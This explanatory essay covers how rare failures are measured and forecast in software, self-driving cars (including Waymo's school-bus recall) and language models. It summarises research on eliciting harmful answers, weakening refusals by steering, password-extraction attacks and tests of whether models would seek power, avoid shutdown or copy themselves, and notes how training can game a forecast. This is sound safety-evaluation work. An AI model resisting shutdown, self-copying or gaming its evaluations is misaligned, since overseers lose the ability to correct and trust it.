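If an observer has no prior knowledge of a program's reliability, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For even odds of a billion hours, the observer would first need to see a billion hours without failure. Prior knowledge can help, but it has to supply nearly all the confidence. In one example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must more or less believe the million-hour figure before testing starts.

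Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement is also slow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it removes a rarer failure. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to each of six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach their target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued.

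According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Airliners nevertheless meet targets of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that regulators combine tests with a design review close enough to give engineers confidence that the system contains few or no faults. This confidence makes the test results stronger evidence. If engineers are 95% confident that the system has no faults, n hours of testing without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. Testing long enough to predict 10⁹ hours would still take too long, but the first year of service may need a prediction of only 10⁵ hours, since few aircraft are flying. That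 requires 10⁴ hours of testing, and each year of safe flight then supports the prediction for the next.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that learned systems cannot currently get this help, because nobody understands their internal workings well enough to justify the initial confidence. The developer of a neural network therefore has something close to the even odds of Littlewood and Strigini. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the network with simpler safeguards that engineers can examine. This is hard for driving, because a safeguard that checks for pedestrians may also need a neural network to detect them.

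### When the inputs change

All these calculations assume that test inputs arrive in the same proportions as inputs in use. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of input and fails on 0.5% of all others. If that kind makes up a share w of the inputs, then:

failure rate = w + (1 − w) × 0.005

When 0.1% of test inputs fall in the failure region (w = 0.1%), the measured failure rate is 0.6%. If 2% of inputs fall there in deployment, the actual rate is about 2.5%, because the region's contribution rises from 0.1 to 2 percentage points.

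A bigger test drawn from the same source would not fix this. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of including none from the failure region. A test of a million would include about 1,000 from that region and measure the failure rate very precisely at 0.6%, but that rate would still be wrong for the setting where the developers meant to use the system.

Testers can allow for shift if they can bound its size. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test, because each input's contribution to the rate grows by at most a factor of k. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3k/n. With k = 20, showing a failure rate below one in a million would take 60 million clean tests instead of 3 million. If a kind of input that occurs in use was absent from the test, no finite k is large enough and the bound is useless.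 Self-driving cars are likely to meet such inputs, so any value of k is hard to justify for them.

Testers can find failures faster by choosing difficult inputs, such as pedestrians at dusk. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* recommends test inputs that are both representative and good at exposing failures. These aims conflict, because a test full of difficult scenes overstates the average failure rate. Testers can correct for this by weighting each result by how often that kind of scene occurs on the road, but then they need the frequencies they were trying to do without.

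A good result under one shift does not guarantee a good result under another. For example, a model that works well with a new camera may still be vulnerable to an attacker. In a project that CSET funded and published, a Stanford team evaluated more than 500 image models on animal recognition, cancer classification and satellite images. The team compared five measures, including accuracy on slightly different data, detection of unfamiliar data and resistance to adversarial examples. Most changes to training improved only one measure. The exception was starting from a model already trained on other data, which improved several measures but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

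### Estimating accuracy without labels

A clinic that adopts the skin classifier will soon have thousands of its own photographs, but it may wait months for biopsies to show which diagnoses were right. Researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the photographs alone.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. A classifier usually produces a confidence score with each answer. Using labelled photographs held out of training, the developers choose a threshold so that the share of photographs scoring below it equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is 90% accurate on those photographs, 10% of their scores should fall below the threshold. The developers then run the classifier on the clinic's unlabelled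 photographs. If 25% of the new scores fall below the same threshold, they estimate that the classifier will be 75% accurate there.

This requires only that the share of low confidence scores track the share of errors, even if the scores are not correct probabilities. In the researchers' experiments, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

A second method compares several models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, had found that when they plotted many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on ordinary test data, the points often lay close to a straight line. (They first rescaled both axes with the inverse normal function, Φ⁻¹.) Finding this line takes labels for the new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered a way around this. They measured how often pairs of models gave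 the same answer, which requires no labels, and found that agreement on the new data followed nearly the same line:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on test data) + b

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on test data) + b

Developers can estimate a and b from the first equation and put them into the second. Suppose they find a = 1 and b = −0.5. For a model with 90% accuracy on the ordinary test, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of about 78% on the new data. Where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement usually did not either, so developers can often tell from unlabelled data when not to trust the estimate.

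Neither method can work for every shift. Two clinics could have photographs that look the same, even though lesions of a certain appearance are usually harmless in one and often cancerous in the other. The classifier's answers, confidence scores and agreement with other models would be identical in both clinics, and so would any accuracy estimate made from them, but the classifier's true accuracy would differ. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the shift, identifying a classifier's accuracy is as hard as identifying the best possible classifier.

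Shortcuts are a likely cause of such errors. A chest X-ray model that relies on drains may be confident that a patient without one is healthy. Other models trained on the same images may agree, so both methods could overestimate the model's accuracy in an emergency department, where patients have not yet had drains inserted. Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that a strong linear relationship between accuracy on old and new data is a sign that a benchmark does not properly test for harmful shortcuts. If so, these methods have worked best on the less dangerous kinds of shift.

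Agreement between models has become harder to interpret now that many developers adapt one large pretrained model instead of training from scratch, because copies with a common origin can agree by sharing mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that giving each copy a different random starting point for its final layer restored the agreement-on-the-line pattern, while changing the order of the training data did not do so reliably.

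Even when the line holds, it describes a typical model, and individual models can deviate from it. For the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained, a line would predict almost the same accuracy on pixelated images for every copy, but the results had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. An error of that size may be acceptable to a clinic checking whether accuracy has fallen from 90% to 75%, but it is far too large for verifying a failure rate of one in a million.

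### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Driverless cars have the most extensive public record of any learned system in use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

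Measuring the rate takes much longer than bounding it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, since the relative margin of error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the count. At the death rate of human drivers, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, still short of the 275 million needed even for a fleet with no deaths. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, which would have taken it past 275 million during the summer. At this pace, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take about another 40 years.

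Injuries are more common than deaths, so they give useful results sooner. The table gives Waymo's crashes per million miles and its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's percentages imply about 3, 66 and 156 crashes in the three categories. The intervals are calculated from those counts with the statistical method that Waymo names.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Reduction |
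|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.003–0.04 | 0.23 | 94% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 0.23–0.38 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 0.60–0.83 | 3.91 | 82% |

Human drivers would have had about 50 serious crashes over the same distance. Waymo's three crashes are too few to measure its rate precisely, but the top of the confidence interval is less than a fifth of the human benchmark, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

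Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles, which its safety page lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had a 30% chance of having no serious crashes. By the rule of three, their true rate could be as much as two and a half times the human one.

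These intervals account only for chance, and the human benchmark is also uncertain. It comes from police reports, which omit many crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported, but it doesn't correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons stricter on its cars. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. Analysts have noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The crash rates are therefore good evidence about safety on those roads, but much weaker evidence about safety in snow or in an unmapped town.

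*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, broadly supports the main result. It covers about 50 million miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The reduction for crashes of all kinds was 68% overall, 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was fairly small.

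The average also hides large differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars were in 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 340 predicted from the benchmark. They were in 73 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 139. These front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in many of them another driver may have hit a Waymo from behind.

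RAND's calculation also assumes that the same system drives every mile. Waymo regularly releases new software, and each release may fail in ways that earlier ones did not. Miles driven before a change are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the car still behaves the same way.

### A failure found in service

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars failing to stop in autumn 2025, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). The district said one car drove on just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

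The cars had often stopped or slowed correctly at first. According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus, the software could classify the car as being in the bus's way and make it drive on. The rules to stop for school buses and to avoid holding them up were each sensible, but the first should always have taken priority. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles and traced the fault to software releases from 20 August until 5 November 2025.

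Waymo's crash rates did not reveal this problem because none of the violations led to a collision. The violations were also rare. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the company said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 2,000 a week over the 13 weeks to late November, the 25 recorded violations would amount to about one in a thousand encounters. This estimate is rough, since the fleet was growing and the record of violations was incomplete. At that rate, testers would have needed about 3,000 school-bus encounters with the new software to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and a general test drive of many thousands of miles might include very few of these encounters.

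Knowing about the failure did not make it easy to fix. Waymo finished updating the cars by 17 November, and its chief safety officer told KSAT that they now performed better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin district said that five of its incidents had happened in November after software updates. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, do not attribute this violation to the original software conflict. Waymo's safeguard for uncertain cases had failed. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus while it was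 stopped.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car-safety regulator, later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

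These statements are compatible. The period after the update is much longer than the one before it, and the fleet has been driving more miles, so total violations could be higher even if the rate per encounter has fallen. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because the police can issue a citation only if somebody records the violation. The regulator would need the number of school-bus encounters before and after the update to judge whether it worked, and would also need to know how often human drivers pass stopped buses to judge Waymo's claim about them.

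## Can failures too rare to appear in testing be forecast?

Suppose a chat model nearly always refuses harmful requests, but one prompt in a hundred million is likely to get past its refusals. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that a test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion uses would contain about a hundred. By the rule of three, a million tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below three in a million, which would allow up to 30,000 failures in ten billion uses. Popular systems reach that volume quickly. ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a report cited by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

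The rule of three treats all passed tests alike. Forecasting methods instead measure how close the model came to failing on each test and use the near misses to estimate the risk of failure over many more uses.

### Near misses

Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, a prompt that gets a safe answer in one test may get a harmful one in the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five fairly small models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference between the two models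 that the single-answer test did not show.

An automatic judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request, about 63% of requests would have at least one answer flagged by mistake. False alarms probably do not explain most of the result, though, because the same judge flagged answers to only 18% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B.

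The elicitation probability of a prompt, p, is the chance that a model shows a given unwanted behaviour when it answers the prompt once. Prompts with p = 0.001 and p = 0.000000001 will both nearly always pass a single test, but the first is a million times as likely to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that never occurred in testing.

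### Extending a line into the tail

The method starts with a sample of test prompts from the same input distribution as the prompts in use. The developers estimate p for each one and convert it into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A prompt with p = 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, one with p = 0.001 has −1.93, and one with p = 0.5 has 0.37. The score rises without limit as p approaches 1, so a forecast score always converts back to a valid probability.

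The developers then rank the prompts by score. Let S be the share of all prompts that score above a given level. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is about 1 in 1,000 at the highest score, 2 in 1,000 at the second highest, and so on. The developers take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them:

log S = a × score + b

The slope, a, is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Among n prompts in use, the highest score should be close to the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast:

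forecast score = −(log n + b) / a

forecast p = exp(−exp(−forecast score))

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent draws approaches one of three types. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the share of draws above a high level shrinks exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should behave this way.

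Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.001. The real method fits a line to ten points, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The line through these two has a slope of about −8.0 and an intercept b of about −22.4, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the worst prompt's −log p by 0.75.

| Number of prompts | −log p for the worst prompt | p for the worst prompt |
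|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 |

Someone who simply continued the tenfold rise in p would predict 0.01 and then 0.1. The line predicts a slower increase.

Developers can also use the line to estimate how many prompts exceed a chosen level of risk. In the toy case, about one prompt in seven million would have p above 0.1. They can combine the probabilities of n prompts, p₁ to pₙ, into the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once:

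chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even when each prompt looks safe. With 10,000 prompts that each have a 0.0001 probability of failure, it is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse, meaning attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 topics. They tested models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value.

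They also tried a simpler forecast, the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table shows the average error of both methods in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| p for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen p | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
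| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These errors may matter less than their size suggests, because many of the probabilities were tiny. The average absolute error was below 0.02, and confusing one in a billion with one in a trillion would rarely change a decision. The forecasts were more accurate when 900 prompts were used to predict the worst of 90,000, with 86% within a factor of ten.

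Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the curve mostly describes ordinary prompts, and a small error in its shape becomes a large error in the tail.

To save compute, these tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes a single run of the model. A real failure could use many different wordings, so the researchers also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 or 500 full answers to each prompt and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts for the worst prompt were wrong by 0.17 on average. Three-quarters of the time, they correctly predicted when the highest p would exceed 0.5. This method takes much more compute, since 1,000 test prompts with 100 answers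 each require 100,000 answers. It also can't distinguish between very small probabilities. A prompt with p = 0.0001 would usually produce no failures in 100 answers, just like a prompt with p = 0.

The method also worked on prompts that nobody had written to cause harm. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They used multiple-choice questions to test whether the model would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller when no test prompt had raised the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The errors were then 0.14 and 0.18. A model's answers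 to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

All these forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test. Jones and colleagues expect them to extend to billions, but checking this would have been too expensive. The test prompts and the later ones also came from the same source, whereas people who want to misuse a model adapt their prompts to what works.

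### Why forecasts can be far too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real users' prompts that were marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated this probability for the worst prompt in all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but it occurred when forecasting for only about eight times as many prompts as were tested.

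To explain such errors, they split them into parts. With a small remainder left out, their result is:

forecast score − highest score in use ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

The rank term is noise from the choice of test prompts. The method treats the riskiest of 100 test prompts as a one-in-101 prompt. By luck, it may be a one-in-50 or a one-in-500 prompt, and the average on a logarithmic scale is about one in 180. The method therefore somewhat overestimates how common high scores are, which usually makes the forecast too high. Apart from its scale, this noise is the same for every model.

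The curvature term arises when the tail is not straight. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as prompts become rarer, and too low if they rise faster. The size and direction of this error depend on the model. For example, the tail of a normal distribution bends towards lower scores, so a straight line overshoots it.

The occupancy term appears when the prompts in use include a rare, risky kind that is missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a certain trick. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including none of these, while a million uses would include about ten. The line then describes only ordinary prompts, even though the worst prompt in use contains the trick.

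However well the curve is fitted, a forecast based only on test scores can miss failures caused by prompts unlike those in the test. Imagine two models that respond identically to ordinary prompts, but only one of them nearly always fails when a prompt contains a certain trick. If the test contains no such prompts, both models produce the same scores, so any forecaster that uses only those scores must make the same forecast for both and be wrong about at least one. Telling the models apart requires information from outside the test, such as knowledge of the trick or of how the models work.

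This may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Jones and colleagues generated the prompts for each misuse topic by giving one model a single instruction, which probably made the prompts more alike than those of real users. But the studies also used different models and measured different behaviours, and neither tested this explanation directly.

Distribution shift is another source of error. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two input distributions can be extremely close by standard measures and still produce very different worst scores once the number of uses is large enough. For example, a change that affects one prompt in ten million would barely alter the results of a test of ordinary performance, but it could determine the worst result in a billion uses.

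### Training a model to fail predictably

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. Their method repeatedly splits a large collection of prompts at random into a small test set and a larger set that represents deployment. It fits the line to the test set, measures how far the worst scores in the larger set are from the line, and adjusts the model to reduce that error.

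Training of this kind could reduce forecast error by making the model worse. If the forecast is too low, an easy way to correct it is to make the model riskier on the test prompts. In one trial without a safeguard, the squared forecast error on new prompts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore lets a score influence training only when the change would lower that score.

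The researchers tested the training method with a password game, in which a model is given a secret password and told never to reveal it. Most of the prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password. About 0.3% were much stronger attacks optimised against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them. Training Qwen3-0.6B with the method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, and so the typical error by a factor of about eight. Ordinary safety training, which only lowered the scores, improved the forecast by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the better forecast did not require giving up safety.

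The new training had less of an advantage in a simulated maze, where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid traps that appeared in only 0.15% of layouts. It cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent only to perform better. Adding a correction learned from the training layouts raised the factor to 52 for the new training and 26 for the performance training.

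The main method at first ruined the models' replies to real toxic prompts. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2, making the typical error about 44% smaller, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts. This gain is useful but does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters. The score also covered only the first word or part of a word in each reply, so a model might learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in the reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

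A more serious limitation is that the training prompts already included the rare attacks. The researchers tested the method on new passwords and layouts, but only with kinds of attack and trap that had appeared in training. A developer who has collected examples of a rare danger can use this training to learn more about it from small tests later. The experiments do not show that the training helps with a danger the developer has no examples of.

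### Making rare failures common

Instead of extending a line from near misses, developers can make a rare failure common, count it and then correct for the change. This method is called importance sampling. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 100,000 times. Measuring that rate to within about 10% by direct sampling takes about 100 failures and therefore ten million answers. Now suppose that an altered version of the model gives the same harmful answers one time in ten, and that each of them is 10,000 times as likely as it was under the original. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered version contains about 100 failures. Each one counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimate is:

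100 × (1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1/100,000

Each failure receives a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and in practice these weights vary. If the altered model hardly ever produces a failure that is fairly common under the original, most samples will miss it and give an estimate that is too low. When a sample does include it, its weight will be huge and the estimate may be far too high.

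Angell and colleagues make harmful answers more common by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations, which weakens its tendency to refuse. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. This technique could supply the very small elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues' method requires, with much less computation.

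*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses a model's safety training to amplify its failures. The method compares the probabilities of each next word before and after that training, then shifts the probabilities in the opposite direction until the failure is common. It measures the failure rate there and how quickly the rate changes, then extends a straight line back to estimate the failure rate at the original setting. In tests on programming tasks, where a failure was insecure code, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The method could measure rates down to about one in 100,000 with around 1,000 answers checked for failures, plus a less demanding scan of unchecked ones.

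The same experiments show how importance sampling can go wrong. On one task, none of the amplified model's insecure programs matched those that the original model had written. The reweighted estimates were less than 2% of the true rate, while the straight-line estimate was 1.3 times the true rate. When the amplified model reproduced nearly all the original failures, reweighting was usually more accurate, and one straight-line estimate was five times too high. A developer could not tell which situation applied without the direct measurements that the method is supposed to replace.

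Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble method estimates the probability of a rare failure without altering the model. It starts many answers to the same prompt and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to lead to a failure, then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. Each remaining answer carries a weight that compensates for the copying and dropping, so the estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is poor.

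Poor grouping can still make the method less efficient than direct sampling. In one test, a small model wrote toxic stories with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. Grouping answers by the model's internal state, and later by a toxicity score, made the method about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Using the toxicity score alone made it only 0.38 times as efficient, because the beginning of a story gives little sign of how it will end. Even the best version had a standard deviation between runs of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability it was estimating. The average of 40 runs was accurate, but a single run could be far off.

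Angell and colleagues' method varied even more on this task, with a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, while the reported efficiency figures imply about 2.9 in 100,000 for direct sampling with the same number of answers. The 10- to 20-fold saving in their own tests may therefore not carry over to other models and behaviours. The weighted ensemble was also more accurate when the definition of failure changed after sampling. Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples. Under the widest definition, Angell and colleagues' method was off by 58%, compared with 1% to 14% for versions of the weighted ensemble, which had drawn all its stories from the original model.

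### Searching over inputs as well as answers

These sampling methods estimate how often a known prompt produces a failure, but not how often users will send such a prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the second kind of probability in a simplified setting. They used three very small language models that always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so all the randomness came from the input. They asked how often a model would choose one particular token when given random inputs of a certain type, such as strings of computer code.

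The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish token probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely and then reweighted the results.

A rival method recorded the model's internal state on ordinary inputs, split each state into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which gave 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial states. It then calculated how many of these would produce the token, so it did not need to find an actual input that did. The method works only to the extent that the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both methods beat direct sampling.

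Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in that comparison. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and gave an estimate of zero. Without the adjustment, a developer could mistake a zero from a failed search for evidence of safety.

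Parulekar and Liu propose a version of multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, six successive events that each have a one-in-ten chance have a one-in-a-million chance of all happening. The method starts with a set of possible internal states and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. It keeps the closest ones, makes slightly varied copies of them and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that passed each threshold.

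Splitting was less biased than the recombination method, which tended to overestimate, but splitting's errors varied more from token to token. Splitting was usually better when both kinds of error counted about equally, while recombination was better when underestimates counted much more heavily than overestimates, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Splitting also relies on a simplified mathematical description of the model's internal states, and its estimates can be far too low where that description is wrong.

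Nobody can yet apply these results directly to a leading chatbot. The largest model in these tests had four layers, and the researchers specified the input distribution exactly. A company that runs a chatbot can sample past conversations, but it has no formula for the probability of every prompt a user might send.

Schwarzer and Niekum warn that amplifying an AI agent's failures may also be dangerous, even during a test, because it means deliberately causing many severe failures. This is a good reason to extrapolate from near misses instead when the failure could cause harm outside the test.

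### Predicting how many without knowing which

In the toy example, one prompt in seven million has an elicitation probability above 0.1. If that held for ten billion uses, the developers could expect about 1,500 such prompts and at least 150 failures from them. They could use this figure to decide whether to release the model, or how many people they need to review flagged conversations. But they would be extrapolating well beyond the thousandfold range that Jones and colleagues tested, and they could not identify any of the 1,500 prompts.

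Developers can look for clues in the test by reading the ten riskiest prompts and checking what they have in common. A shared feature may reveal a failure region if the riskiest prompts in use are of the same kind, but it may mislead developers if those prompts are of a kind the test missed. Even a correct guess about the kind of request may not be precise enough, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

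Methods that make failures common reveal more, because they produce examples. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) looked for extremely hard-to-read stories from a tiny model trained on children's stories. They repeatedly cut off a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and favoured harder text when choosing which changes to keep. With about the same amount of generated text, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could, though the smallest estimates were probably reliable only to the nearest power of ten.

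Many of the unreadable stories consisted of one syllable repeated over and over. This suggests that a simple filter could stop such an answer while the model is still writing it. But the researchers had chosen both the prompt and the kind of failure in advance. A developer can use this approach to learn what a known failure looks like, but still has to work out which other prompts to examine.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. Developers could update the line as new prompts arrive and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. The prompts would then come from real use, and a new kind of risky prompt could raise the forecast before it caused a failure, if some of its early examples were near misses. There would be no warning if the first example made the model fail almost every time.

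## When does the comparison with insurance hold, and when does it break?

Insurers cannot predict individual losses, but they can plan for them by pooling, which means combining many separate risks so that the total loss becomes predictable. Pooling relies on the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent cases gets closer to its expected value as the number of cases grows.

Flo and Rudolf, who spent a month exploring whether to start an insurance company for AI, illustrate this with flood policies. Each policy costs £100 and has a 10% chance of paying out £600, so the insurer expects to make £40 on it. An insurer with ten policies and no reserves collects £1,000 and goes bankrupt if two or more houses flood, which has a 26% chance of happening. An insurer with 100 policies goes bankrupt only if at least 17 houses flood, and the chance of that is about 2%. (Flo and Rudolf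 give 0.2%, which is the chance of 20 or more floods.)

This works only if the houses flood independently. If all 100 stood on the same river and always flooded together, the insurer would have a 10% chance of owing £60,000 after collecting £10,000. Selling more policies on that river would increase the possible loss without making it less likely.

### How much correlation a pool can bear

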